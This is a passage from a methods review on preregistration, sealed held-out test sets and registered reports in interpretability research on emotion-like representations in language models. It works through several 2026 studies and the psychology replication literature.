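| File hash, a short code computed from the file | The released plan is the one the team hashed, since changing a single comma gives a different code | The date, unless the team posted the hash publicly at the time, and whether the team also hashed other plans |

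A team that wants to keep its prompts private until the study is over can post a hash of its plan on the day it finishes the plan and release the file later. But a team could hash ten plans with different predictions and later reveal only the one whose prediction came true. A public registry makes this harder because all ten entries would eventually be visible.

These records establish when the plan existed, but they don't show that the team had not already seen the data. Readers have to trust the team on this or look for other evidence.

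### Hollowell's registration

Hollowell's October 2026 study of six Gemma 2 models is probably the most fully documented preregistration of a psychological construct in interpretability. Hollowell gave every analysis one of three levels of commitment. For registered analyses, Hollowell specified the measure, the predicted direction and any floor in a plan locked on 20 July 2026, before vectors were extracted from five of the six models. For pre-stated analyses, Hollowell fixed the plan after the registered work but before running the analysis. Hollowell labels all other analyses as unregistered wherever they appear. Results for the sixth model, the 27B base model, had already been published by Hollowell, so the predictions about size were not blind at the upper end.

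Hollowell set a minimum of .15 for differences between correlations with human ratings. With 45 rated words, the standard error of a difference between two independent correlations near .6 is about .14, which Hollowell rounded up. For shares of variance, the minimum was 1.0 percentage point, the size of a mismatch between a caption and a figure in the paper by Sofroniew's team. Setting these minimums early prevented Hollowell from later treating a small difference as important. But both are based on measurement error, and a team would do better to ask how large a difference would matter for its claim.

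The .15 floor was also too strict, because both correlations in each comparison used the same words. On average, instruction tuning lowered the arousal correlation by .083, which counts as null under that floor. An unregistered analysis that allowed for the shared words gave an interval from −.129 to −.045, so the drop is probably real for those words. Hollowell therefore describes null verdicts as differences below a floor, not as proof that nothing changed.

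Hollowell applied the Holm correction within three families of comparisons: eleven on the effect of tuning, ten on the effect of size, and one on whether the effect of tuning depends on size. A difference with a *p*-value had to remain significant after the correction and also reach its floor for size. For example, tuning reduced the second component's share of variance by 0.32 points, with a *p*-value of about 2 in 10 billion, but the verdict was null because the drop was below the floor.

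Several of the predictions failed:

| Registered prediction | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The first component's share of variance rises with size | Fell 4.88 points in base models and 4.62 in tuned ones | Real, in the opposite direction |
| The valence correlation rises with size | Rose .01 in both | Null |
| The arousal correlation rises strongly with size | Rose .17 and .22, neither significant | A lead, which depends on the layer |
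| Tuning raises the valence correlation | Rose .056 | Null |
| Tuning raises the arousal correlation | Fell .083 | Null, with the wrong sign |
| Base and tuned models of one size agree more closely than models of different sizes | No consistent difference | Not supported |
| Arousal leaves the second component when only the 45 rated words define the components | Left it in all six models | As predicted |

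Hollowell had expected the first component, which tracks how pleasant an emotion is, to account for slightly more of the variance in larger models. In the base models, its share instead fell from 31.6% to 26.7%. Without the registration, a researcher could easily have presented this fall as expected, for instance because larger models draw finer distinctions between emotions. If the share had risen, a researcher could have said that larger models organise emotions more cleanly.

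The follow-up analyses are labeled as unregistered. In one of them, a simple classifier identified the right emotion out of 171 about equally well at every model size, so the larger models don't seem to represent emotions less distinctly. Size may not be the cause of the fall, because Google trained the 27B model from scratch but trained the smaller ones to imitate a larger model.

### What changed after the plan

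An appendix to Hollowell's paper compares the registration with what happened. The registration named the three families but did not list the comparisons in them. Hollowell listed them on 25 July, after extracting the vectors and with each model's measured values visible, but before grading any comparison. Hollowell also replaced a registered "trend" across three sizes with a comparison of the smallest and largest then, and chose a test for one measure that had none.

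These late choices don't seem to have changed any verdict, though they could have, because removing comparisons from a family makes it easier for the rest to pass. Every graded comparison with a *p*-value below .05 either fell short of its floor or, like the first component's fall, was so strong that the length of the list didn't matter. The 9B models also lie between the other two sizes on that measure, so testing for a trend would hardly have changed the conclusion. The larger problem is that at least three predictions about size were never graded, because Hollowell left those measures off the list.

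Another gap in a pre-stated test was the lack of a significance threshold. Hollowell predicted that tuning would lower a model's readings on five emotion vectors, chiefly "regretful", "remorseful" and "guilty", in a set of scenarios. All five fell, and the *p*-value for the main three together was .056. Hollowell chose a threshold of .05 after seeing this result, so the prediction failed, though it would have succeeded at .10.

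Readers can weigh these choices only because Hollowell disclosed them and released a list showing the outcome of every registered item. Many researchers drop registered hypotheses without comment. In *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, Maziarz cites a 2023 study by van den Akker and colleagues, in which researchers had left at least one planned hypothesis unreported in about half of preregistered psychology experiments.

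### Twelve predictions that missed

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, studied function vectors, which are directions that make a model perform a task such as giving the opposite of a word. The study doesn't concern a psychological construct, but its predictions are unusually easy to check. For each of twelve tasks, Nadaf gave a range for how often steering would work, and reports having done so before running any models. The average over six models came out above the range every time. Half of the tasks show the pattern:

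| Task | Predicted success | Observed success | Nadaf's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form the plural | .30–.50 | .958 | Falsified |
| Form the past tense | .35–.55 | .914 | Falsified |
| Give the first letter | .05–.20 | .632 | Falsified |
| Write in capitals | .00–.05 | .473 | Falsified |
| Name the category | .25–.45 | .508 | Partially confirmed |
| Reverse the sentiment | .00–.05 | .112 | Partially confirmed |

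Nadaf counts six predictions as falsified and six as partially confirmed. "Partially confirmed" means the result was "slightly above" the predicted range, but "slightly" has no numerical definition, and the label is applied to a result more than twice the predicted maximum. If the plan had defined any result outside the range as a miss, all twelve predictions would have counted as falsified.

Twelve misses in the same direction probably share a cause. Nadaf reports the best accuracy across all the layers and strengths tried, which inflates the results, and the predictions may not have allowed for that. But reporting the best result is unlikely to raise a success rate from .50 to .958 on its own, so Nadaf probably also underestimated the method.

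Nadaf included the capitals task as a negative control, expecting steering to fail, but it succeeded 47% of the time. Without the table of predictions, this would look like an ordinary positive result rather than evidence that the theory used to choose the tasks was wrong about what these models can do. The main hypothesis also failed. Nadaf expected to find tasks where the right answer was readable in the middle layers but steering did not work. This happened in only 3 of 72 combinations of task and model, while steering worked without a readable answer in 10.

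Labels also help when a paper mixes planned and unplanned results. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined the data researchers use to score descriptions of latents. A rule that ignored the description and checked only whether the middle token was marked reached .979, compared with .838 for the AI judges and .5 for guessing. Chen had registered that a score above .6 would count as the data set giving away the answer. A different rule beat GPT-4's published scores on another benchmark, but Chen labels that result post hoc, so it deserves less weight. Chen also reports that a registered test did not show that the giveaway changes how latents rank, which limits how much the findings undermine earlier work.

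### Running the model before filing the plan

Preregistration is especially vulnerable in this field because a team can run the whole study privately, then write a plan that predicts what it found. With an open model, this may take only an afternoon and cost little, and nobody outside the team will know.

Repeating a study also offers less protection against chance findings than it does in psychology. A psychologist who repeats a pilot study recruits new participants, so an effect that arose by chance will probably disappear, whereas a network that processes the same texts again returns nearly the same activations. When Hollowell extracted the vectors for the 27B base model a second time, they matched the first set to about one part in a billion. A team that registers a plan after trying it on the same texts therefore already knows the result.

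Suppose a direction has no real effect and a team privately tries fifteen independent versions of its prompts. The chance that at least one gives a significant result at the 5% level is 1 − .95¹⁵, or 54%. If the team then registers a version that worked, it will succeed again almost every time on the same texts with the same settings, but only about 5% of the time on new texts. A plan is therefore much stronger when the team also has a sealed test set, because the earlier attempts don't raise the false-positive rate of a test on new material.

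On Vaccaro's form, researchers disclose their private runs by stating how many versions of the prompt they tried, which models they tested and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. They also confirm that they have not begun collecting data. For the desperation study, the team might write that it had steered the 9B model with three versions of the direction on 40 tasks, that cheating rose with only one version, and that it had not yet run the 27B model on any of the stories or tasks. Readers would then know that the team had picked one version out of three and had made its prediction before running the main test.

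Vaccaro acknowledges that a dishonest team can lie on the form. The form is still useful because teams commonly leave pilot runs out of a paper and can plausibly deny hiding them, while false statements in a dated document are uncommon and can't be plausibly denied. It also helps honest teams, who may otherwise forget how many versions they tried.

Vaccaro quotes the economist John Horton and colleagues, who doubted in 2023 that preregistration has much benefit when an experiment takes 30 seconds and costs a dollar. Critics can simply rerun an experiment like that. Vaccaro replies that published code reproduces only the version the authors chose, and that few reviewers have time to search for the abandoned versions. Researchers doing a meta-analysis face a similar problem because redoing the analysis costs almost nothing, and registering plans for meta-analyses is now widely accepted.

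Pilot runs are often necessary, and a plan can include them. In what Vaccaro calls a staged preregistration, researchers register the first stage and the rules for what they will do next. The desperation plan's dose rule for steering strength is one example.

### When honest plans conflict

Maziarz argues that preregistration would not end the replication crisis even if every team filed a complete plan and followed it exactly. The argument is that journals reward results that differ from earlier ones, and results often depend on small choices of design and analysis, so teams have a reason to register designs they expect to give a new answer. Maziarz calls this "pre-hacking" and expects it to fill the literature with careful, preregistered studies that contradict one another.

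This could easily happen with emotion vectors. A team that has read the layer-by-layer results of van der Ben and colleagues could preregister an analysis at layer 16 of Gemma-4-E4B and confirm the valence finding, or preregister one at layer 28, citing the two-thirds rule, and report that the finding fails. In either case, the team could follow its plan exactly and truthfully disclose that it had run no pilots, even though it had used the published results as a pilot.

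Public registries solve part of the problem. If twenty teams register the same test of an effect that doesn't exist, on average one will get a false positive, and readers can compare that result with the other nineteen. But as Maziarz points out, if the twenty designs differ, the results will vary by more than chance, and counting them no longer gives a reliable answer.

The argument is about whole fields, so a single registered prediction can still be useful. But the argument does imply that a plan should explain why the team chose its layer and texts over those in earlier work, and what the team already knew about the alternatives. Vaccaro suggests registering a multiverse of analyses along with a rule for combining the results, which Maziarz also lists among the more promising reforms. If that is too much work, a team departing from an earlier study can register the earlier design as a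 second analysis and run both, so that readers will know any disagreement between the two comes from the method.

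## Keeping data, constructs and models back for confirmation

A team that has already tried its study in private can still test its claim fairly if it uses material it has never run. The team does not use this held-out confirmation set until it has fixed every step of the analysis. The set usually consists of prompts, but a team can also hold back some of the emotions it studies or a whole model.

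### What each kind of held-out material tests

| Held back | What a pass makes unlikely | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts, same topics and writer | The result came from a few odd texts | Topics, style and vocabulary stay the same |
| New topics | The direction tracks a subject, such as hospitals | The writer's habits stay the same |
| A new writer | The direction tracks one writer's style | Both writers may put frightened people in the same situations |
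| Emotions never used | The method works only for the emotions that shaped it | All the texts may share a flaw |
| An autoencoder with another seed | The latent is an accident of one training run | The texts stay the same |
| Another model | The result is peculiar to one network | The texts and measures stay the same |

A result that passes one of these tests can fail any of the others. For example, if a team runs its old stories through a new model and finds a similar fear direction, the direction may still represent confinement, because both models were given the same stories about trapped people.

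A team can hold back some members of a construct. If it claims that unpleasant emotions make a model cautious, it could develop its method on fear, guilt and sadness, and keep disgust, envy and boredom for the end. The choice of members can change the results a great deal. Hollowell recomputed the principal components of Gemma's emotion vectors from random sets of 27 emotions instead of all 171. In two out of three sets, arousal no longer fell on the second component, and the median correlation with human ratings dropped from .67 to .43. This probably explains why another team, which used 27 emotions, found no single component for arousal.

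### Why a random split leaks

Sofroniew's team had Claude write twelve stories for every combination of emotion and topic. If another team set aside a random fifth of such stories for confirmation, each held-out story would share its emotion, topic and writer with an average of 8.8 stories in the other four-fifths. If Claude tends to write grief in a kitchen as a story about a dead wife's recipe cards, a probe can learn to associate recipe cards with grief. It would then do well on the held-out stories because they mention recipe cards too. This is leakage, in which information about the test material reaches the analysis through the material used to develop it.

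Modgil (2026), in *Readable Is Not Steerable*, had to avoid the same problem with computer simulations of fluid flow. Each simulation produces a series of snapshots, and neighbouring snapshots are nearly identical. Modgil therefore kept all snapshots from each simulation on the same side of the split, and checked that later test sets shared no random seeds or starting conditions with the original training data.

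Researchers can also hold out whole topics when they use emotion stories, for instance by developing the method on 80 topics and testing it on the other 20. The held-out stories would still share the writer's style. Hollowell's word counts matched emotions well even across different topics, and one model had written all the stories. A stricter test would use new topics and a new writer. If the result failed, the team could change the topics and the writer separately to find out which mattered.

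Information can also leak while the team prepares its data. The grand mean and the neutral components should come only from the development texts. Matched texts, such as one of Keeman's emotional scenes and its neutral counterpart, should stay on the same side of the split.

### One test on a hundred fresh prompts

Suppose a team searches 32,000 latents on 100 prompts rated for fear, and the best latent correlates with the ratings at *r* = .42. If the latents were independent and none were related to fear, the best would still reach .42 about one time in five. The team records its choice, writes 100 new prompts on new topics and runs a single test.

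When the true correlation is zero, the standard error is 1/√(*n* − 1), which is about .10 for 100 prompts, so a correlation has to reach about .20 to be significant at the 5% level. The team passes the latent if the new correlation is at least .20 and has the same sign as before. An unrelated latent would pass 2.5% of the time. The team doesn't need to correct for the other 31,999 latents, because it tests only one on these prompts.

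If the new correlation is .31, the latent passes. The team should report .31, with a 95% interval from .12 to .48, and leave the original .42 out of the estimate because the search inflated it. If the new correlation is .11, the latent fails. Because the interval then runs from −.09 to .30, the team can say that it did not confirm the association, but not that the latent is unrelated to fear.

A smaller true correlation takes more prompts to detect. The number needed is approximately

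*n* = 3 + [(1.96 + *z*) / artanh(*r*)]²

where *r* is the true correlation and *z* is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting it or 1.28 for a 90% chance.

| True correlation | Prompts for an 80% chance | Prompts for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| .42 | 43 | 56 |
| .30 | 85 | 113 |
| .20 | 194 | 259 |
| .10 | 783 | 1,047 |

A team that treated the estimate of .42 as the true correlation might write only 43 new prompts. If the true correlation were .20, the team would fail to detect it about three times in four. It would do better to choose the smallest correlation that would matter for its claim and write enough prompts to detect that.

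These figures assume that the prompts are independent. Ten prompts on one topic usually give the team less information than ten prompts on ten topics. If prompts share topics, the team should estimate its uncertainty by resampling whole topics.

### Sealed tests on sign errors and fluid flow

Two studies from November 2026 fixed their plans in advance and held back their test data. Both tested whether researchers can steer a network using what they can read from it, though neither study concerns psychology.

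Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied mathematical solutions in which a language model writes one wrong plus or minus sign but gets the rest of the arithmetic right. They tested five open models on two tasks, determinants and integration by parts. They used 1,000 discovery cases to choose the layers to test, a direction for the sign and a pass mark for each prediction, and kept 2,253 other cases for confirmation.

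One team committed its plan, held-out cases and chosen layers to a code repository before measuring any model's internals on those cases. The team could still have run the cases early, so readers have to trust it and the commit history. The models had already written the held-out solutions, and only the internal measurements were new. A team that had finished a set of stories but not recorded any activations would be in the same position.

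Of 29 scored predictions, 23 passed. One of the 23 was a steering test that the team labelled exploratory and added after freezing the plan for the model tested. Four of the six misses were on Gemma. Agarwal and colleagues attribute them to a poor choice of layers in the plan, but they kept those layers when scoring the predictions. However, the paper is inconsistent about which Gemma layers were frozen. The main text says that layers 58 and 60 were frozen on discovery data, while an appendix says that the plan specified layers 55 and 58 and that 58 and 60 looked better later, on the held-out data. Gemma's steering results may therefore not be fully held out.

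To read the sign, the team measured how strongly each layer favoured the sign the model went on to write. In most errors this preference peaked in the last quarter of the network. To steer, they subtracted the sign direction just before the model wrote a wrong minus, and counted how often the sign changed:

| Model | Determinant errors with a late peak | Held-out determinant errors changed | Held-out integration errors changed |
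|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% | 42 of 121 (35%) | 13 of 14 (93%) |
| Mistral Small 24B | 95% | 39 of 114 (34%) | 39 of 56 (70%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 72% | 17 of 41 (41%) | 15 of 28 (54%) |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 80% | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Phi-4 14B | 97% | 5 of 122 (4%) | 3 of 68 (4%) |

Phi had the most consistent location and was by far the hardest model to steer. The team had predicted that steering would change at most 10% of Phi's signs, though it could draw on Phi's discovery cases when making that prediction. Steering in random directions of the same size changed 1 of 923 signs across all the models.

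Agarwal and colleagues also tested steering on correct answers. In Llama, subtracting the direction spoiled 131 of 138 correct minus signs in determinants and none of 72 correct plus signs. The direction therefore represents "minus" rather than "mistake", but a team that had tested it only on errors could easily have called it an error direction.

Modgil trained small networks on the simulated flows and, in two of three studies, used code to restrict access to the test data. The program loaded the data only if the final evaluation script requested it and the registered plan was unchanged. Modgil also published a hash of each trained network before opening the data, so nobody could swap in a better one later. Each test set could be used only once. When a question came up afterwards about one network, Modgil answered it with exploratory data instead of reopening the test set.

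In early exploratory work, Modgil tried to steer 21 networks along their main axes of variation, but none of the 84 directions changed the output by the minimum amount. Another direction predicted how a flow's energy was divided between large and small swirls, with correlations of .97 to .99, but pushing the network along it changed almost nothing. Neither result came from sealed data.

Modgil then redesigned the network to have two usable controls, one for the flow's overall energy and one for the division between large and small swirls. In the sealed test, the energy control worked in all five newly trained networks and the second control worked in three, one short of the pass mark. An alternative rule for finding the second control also worked in three, and at least one of the two rules worked in every network. Modgil reports this combined result but doesn't count it as a success, because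 it gives each network two chances.

New training seeds changed another verdict. Modgil had predicted that a certain training penalty would lower, by at least .20, a measure of how prominent one flow quantity was inside the network. On the sealed data, the measure fell by .262 in the networks from the exploratory phase but by only .149 in newly trained ones, so the prediction failed. A team that finds a fear latent in one autoencoder could likewise discover that the finding doesn't hold in a newly trained one.

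Accurate reading did not guarantee successful steering in either study, so a plan needs separate success criteria for each. For example, detecting desperation in new stories with a probe doesn't confirm that steering with a desperation direction will increase cheating.

### An old method on a new model

Hollowell's September 2026 replication used Gemma 2 27B as the held-out model and kept almost everything else the same. Hollowell changed none of the settings that Sofroniew's team had disclosed, including the emotion words, topics, story prompt, human ratings and division of the emotions into ten groups.

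Sofroniew's team had not released its stories or code, so Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write an equally large set of new stories and 500 neutral dialogues. The replication therefore tests new prompts and a new model together, but not new topics, a new writer or new emotions.

| Result | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance on the first component | About 27% | 26.7% |
| Variance on the second component | About 14% | 13.4% |
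| Valence correlation | .81 | .72 (95% interval .54 to .85) |
| Arousal correlation | .66 | .67 (95% interval .48 to .80) |

The groups of emotions matched less closely. Groups for joy, anger and fear reappeared, but many emotions near the boundaries switched groups even when Hollowell changed only the random seed of the grouping program.

Hollowell also compared the vectors on ordinary text. Pairs of vectors that pointed in similar directions tended to be active on the same words, and the two kinds of similarity correlated at .907. The correlation is weaker support than it seems, because two vectors that point nearly the same way will give similar scores to almost any text.

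Hollowell listed in advance several ways the replication could fail, such as the first two components not separating valence from arousal, but admits, "We did not set numerical thresholds for replication in advance". It is therefore unclear whether a valence correlation of, say, .50 would have counted as a replication, when Gemma's token embeddings alone gave .48. A plan could have required the whole 95% interval to lie above the embedding figure, and the actual result would have met this requirement.

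Another analysis shows how a team can treat a scoring rule it changed after seeing the data. Hollowell wrote twelve scenarios and checked whether the expected emotion vector scored highest on each. It never did. After Hollowell corrected for some vectors scoring high on everything, the expected emotion was in the top 15 for all twelve. Because this correction came after the first test failed, Hollowell calls the result a clue and asks anyone who repeats the analysis to set the scoring rule beforehand. New scenarios would make the repeat a proper confirmation.

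### Preregistering for a model that does not exist yet

Gemma 2 was already public when Hollowell began, so readers have to trust that nobody tuned the method to it. To remove that doubt, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that a team finalize its procedure on current models, then register it with a rule for which future models are eligible. The team then runs the study on the first eligible model to come out.

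They tested the idea on two questions with known answers. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, and the researchers assumed none were. In the other, models judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, and the second day had fewer about half the time. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models. They counted a result as a false finding, or "hack", if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

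The next model failed to reproduce 17 of 23 hacks on the reviews and 32 of 44 on the diaries. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 13% of the reviews as AI-written when it received them ten at a time, while the next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, labelled none. Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol, which they registered in March 2026. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, failed to reproduce six of seven hacks.

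The diary result is close to what chance alone would produce. With 100 fair coin tosses, 53 or more heads come up 31% of the time, so 69% of such hacks would fail to recur, compared with the reported 73%. The answers were not coin tosses, since every model saw the same diaries, but only two of the 44 hacks reached the 59% needed for significance with 100 pairs. The test therefore mainly shows that flukes tend not to recur, and is weaker evidence about a bias that many models share.

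The protocol did not make real effects harder to find. When the researchers selected diaries so that the second day really was lower more often, the next model detected the difference about as often as a repeat run on the same model did. The median wait from a random date to the next eligible release from four large companies was only about ten days.

For a study of activations, the next model must have open weights. Its activations don't exist when the team files its plan, so the team cannot have run the study privately. For the desperation study, the team could commit to using the next open-weight, instruction-tuned model with 20 to 40 billion parameters from any of three companies listed in the plan. It should exclude models built on weights that are already public, since it could have tested those. It should also state in the plan what it will do if no eligible model is released within,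 say, a year.

The team cannot reuse its desperation direction in the new model, which may have a different number of activations per token and will arrange them differently. Instead, it has to register the procedure for finding and applying a new direction. The procedure uses the same stories, specifies the layer as a fraction of the network's depth with a rounding rule, and sets the steering strength by the dose rule. A claim about a latent is harder to register because the new model will have no autoencoder at first. The plan would have to specify how the team will train one and identify the matching latent.

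The plan also needs a rule for unsuitable models. Thomas and colleagues dropped any model that gave invalid answers more than half the time and moved on to the next. The team could do the same with any model that fails the desperation plan's conditions for a valid test.

If the effect doesn't appear in the new model, either the original finding was a fluke or the new model works differently. Running the same plan on the original model with fresh prompts can help the team distinguish between these explanations.

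### How a confirmation set wears out

A confirmation set loses value each time a team sees a result from it and then changes the analysis. Suppose a team has 30 latents that are unrelated to fear. It checks each one on the same 100 held-out prompts and notes only whether its correlation with fear is positive or negative. It keeps all 30, reverses the sign of those with negative correlations, and averages them into a single fear score. On those prompts, the score will correlate with fear at about .40, twice the level needed to pass. On new prompts, the correlation will average zero.

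*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) analyses this problem and proposes a reusable holdout. The team works freely on its development data but can query the held-out data only through a program. If a result is about the same on both sets, the program confirms this and reveals nothing else. If the two differ, it returns an estimate with random noise added. Because the program reveals so little about the held-out data, the team can make a very large number of queries, as long as the number of results that fail to hold up is no more than roughly the square of the held-out set's size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes an alternative that returns only yes or no and handles a wider range of hypotheses.

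Dwork and colleagues also give a simpler argument that a small team can apply by hand. After *k* yes-or-no answers, the team could have been led to at most 2*ᵏ* different analyses. Dividing the significance level by 2*ᵏ* therefore keeps the overall chance of a false positive below 5%. With 100 prompts, the correlation needed for significance in the final test rises from .20 to about .31 after five such answers and about .39 after ten.

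It is often easier to retire the set of prompts after one use, as Modgil did, and write new ones. Human ratings are harder to replace. Sofroniew's team and Hollowell used the same 45 rated words, so anyone designing a new study can already read how those words behaved. Hollowell found a newer collection with ratings for 161 of the 171 emotions, but has already compared Gemma's vectors with those too.

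## Registered reports and outside review

A team can write a careful plan, test its claim on held-out prompts and still struggle to publish because the effect did not appear. If journals mostly accept successes, readers will overestimate how often such effects occur, even when every published study followed its plan. Registered reports address this problem by having the journal decide whether to publish before the results exist.

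### Two rounds of review

In the first stage of a registered report, the team submits its introduction, hypotheses and methods before it collects or analyses any data. Reviewers can ask for changes. If the journal is satisfied, it gives an in-principle acceptance, a promise to publish whatever the team finds as long as it carries out the plan. In the second stage, reviewers compare the finished paper with the plan. *Preregistering NLP Research* (van Miltenburg et al., 2021) explains that the team can still depart from the plan but has to identify each departure.

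With preregistration alone, researchers commit to a plan, but nobody has to review it, and editors still see the results before deciding whether to publish. *Report from Dagstuhl Seminar 23031* (2023), which covers research on search and recommendation systems, describes another option, results-blind review. Reviewers judge a finished paper with the results hidden, which keeps a preference for successful results from affecting the decision, but by then it is too late to fix the study's design.

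| Format | Outsiders review the plan before the study | Journal decides without seeing the results |
|---|---|---|
| Preregistration | No | No |
| Results-blind review | No | Yes |
| Registered report | Yes | Yes |

In the desperation study, a lead of 7 percentage points over the situation direction would count as unclear. An ordinary journal might reject that paper, or the team might play down the plan and present the 7 points as a success. With an in-principle acceptance, the team would not need to present the result that way. Reviewers could also question the 10-point floor or the choice of layer before the team ran the study, which would make pre-hacking harder.

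Bastian (2024), in *Study Preregistration and Avoiding the Methods Fetish/Demonization Trap*, reports that Chris Chambers, who introduced the modern registered report format, listed its limitations at a Royal Society meeting. Reviewing the plan adds time, and the format suits a single study better than a research programme that produces several papers from one plan. Peer Community in Registered Reports, launched in 2021, tries to shorten the wait by booking reviewers while the team is still writing the plan. It reviews plans independently of any journal, and about three dozen journals have agreed to accept what it approves.

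A months-long review is a particular problem when the experiment takes an afternoon on an open model, because the team may be tempted to run it before the review ends. Registering the study for a model that does not exist yet would remove much of that temptation.

### What registered reports changed in psychology

The parapsychologist Martin Johnson started an early version of the format in the mid-1970s at the *European Journal of Parapsychology*. *Registered reports*, a retrospective comparison of the journal's registered and unregistered papers over seventeen years, found circumstantial evidence that the approach reduced questionable research practices. Parapsychology is unusually useful for this comparison because, if telepathy does not exist, the field is a null control, and any excess of positive results must come from chance or from how people do and publish the research.

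In the best-known modern comparison, *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared the 71 registered reports that psychologists had published by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

The 96% rate of positive results is hard to believe as a record of what psychologists found. Even if every hypothesis had been true, the studies would have needed a 96% chance of detecting the effect, and many psychology studies are too small for that. The 44% rate is easier to explain, since studies with a 90% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% false-positive rate would produce it if a little under half of the hypotheses were true.

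Scheel and colleagues suggest that less publication bias, fewer false positives or both plausibly explain part of the lower share of positive results in registered reports. They did not assign papers to a format at random, so other differences could contribute. Researchers may choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses, or to recheck findings they already doubt. A low share of positive results also doesn't prove quality, since a badly designed measure will miss real effects too. First-stage reviewers can guard against this by requiring conditions for a valid test, such as the desperation plan's rule that the direction must first separate desperate characters from composed ones.

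More direct evidence shows that preregistration without review leaves gaps. Bastian describes a 2021 analysis by Aline Claesen and colleagues of the first 27 studies to earn a preregistration badge in *Psychological Science*. Only three either followed their plans completely or disclosed every deviation. Fourteen included unregistered analyses, which the researchers disclosed in only three cases. Some deviations were trivial, but a reader who relied on the badge would also have missed the serious ones. In economics, Abel Brodeur and colleagues found no difference in signs of p-hacking between registered and unregistered trials, although trials with full analysis plans seemed to show fewer signs of it.

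### A retraction over preregistration claims

In 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted a 2023 study by Protzko and colleagues that had seemed to show how well such reforms work. Their replications of newly discovered effects gave significant results in 86% of attempts, compared with about 50% in earlier projects. The researchers credited practices including large samples, transparency and preregistration.

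Bak-Coleman and Devezer had pointed out in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour* that replicability was not the project's original outcome and that the researchers had not preregistered their analyses of replicability, although the project's paper said they had. The researchers had originally set out to test whether effects decline simply because scientists study them.

*Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (Jessica Hullman, 2024) quotes the retraction notice, which also cites "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data". Hullman had publicly criticised the retracted paper before the journal asked her to review it for the investigation, which lasted more than seven months. The paper claimed that the pilot studies were preregistered too, but she found only a handful of preregistrations for them. It also used "original discovery" sometimes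 for effects from the pilots and sometimes for effects from the later confirmatory studies, so it was unclear what the 86% referred to.

The authors included the head of the Center for Open Science, which promotes preregistration, and a member of Data Colada, a group known for exposing questionable research. Their experience with these methods evidently did not prevent the problem, and neither did ordinary peer review, even though two reviewers had raised the missing details about the pilots before publication.

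The retraction removes one piece of evidence that preregistration improves replicability, but it does not show that preregistration fails to do so. The 86% had also looked remarkable because replication rates elsewhere are much lower. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), researchers tried to replicate 274 positive claims from papers published between 2009 and 2018 and succeeded with 151 (55%).

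A reviewer of an interpretability paper should check whether the registered plan includes the claim in the paper's title. A team might register a steering test, then base its main claim on a latent it noticed afterwards, and still call the study preregistered. Second-stage reviewers of a registered report have the accepted plan, so they are well placed to catch such a switch, but they still have to compare the paper with the plan.

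### Proposals in machine learning

There seem to be no registered reports on psychological constructs in neural networks. Searches of interpretability and machine learning preprints found only proposals and debate about the format, though they could have missed completed reports, especially from workshops.

Researchers held preregistration workshops at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2019 and at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2020 and 2021. Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, wrote that the 2019 and 2021 workshops did not yet seem to have led to publications or changed practice, although the 2021 organisers had promised papers. In 2021, van Miltenburg and colleagues knew of no journal in natural language processing that offered registered reports. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Driven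 Research* (2023) reports that the journal *ACM Transactions on Recommender Systems* allows preregistration, which the paper describes as a journal deciding on the basis of the research plan.

*Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) notes that the early feedback from registered reports is more valuable as computing costs rise, because reviewers can catch a flaw before the team pays for the run. The benefit is greater for training a new set of autoencoders than for steering a small model.

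*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposed a lighter, two-phase procedure without peer review. Before training a model, researchers record their question, outcome, data, measure of success and baselines. After training but before opening the test data, they record the final method and settings. The first phase matters because how the question is framed can determine the result. In an earlier study of social media posts, predicting whether a post would get at least ten reposts gave nearly 100% accuracy because few posts do, but predicting the number of reposts explained only about 35% of the variation.

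Six doctoral students tried the preregistration form on a data set about depression in teenagers. In *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, Hullman, who worked on the proposal, reports that half of them would respond to a disappointing test result in ways that could invalidate the test, such as retuning the model and testing again on the same data. The researchers had just explained the purpose of the form to them. Hullman concludes that the procedure is "still an honor system". It would depend less on trust if a journal reviewed the first form and held the test data itself.

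### Published commentary on a global workspace

In July 2026, Anthropic used a different safeguard when it published a paper on Claude's internal representations together with commentaries from outside experts, who had seen drafts. The paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* by Gurnee and colleagues, concerns a construct at least as contested as emotion. Global workspace theory holds that information becomes consciously accessible to a person when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues argue that language models have something with a similar function, but take no position on whether models have experiences.

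The Jacobian lens is a method for finding representations that a model can put into words. It gives every token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer, calculated from how a small change in activations would affect what the model says now or later, averaged over 1,000 prompts. At any moment, only a few dozen of the directions are strongly active, and together they account for less than 10% of the variance in activations.

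The team found that the model also reasons with these representations. In one experiment, the researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one. When asked which language the passage was in, Claude answered French, but when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. This fits a division between information available for flexible use and automatic processing.

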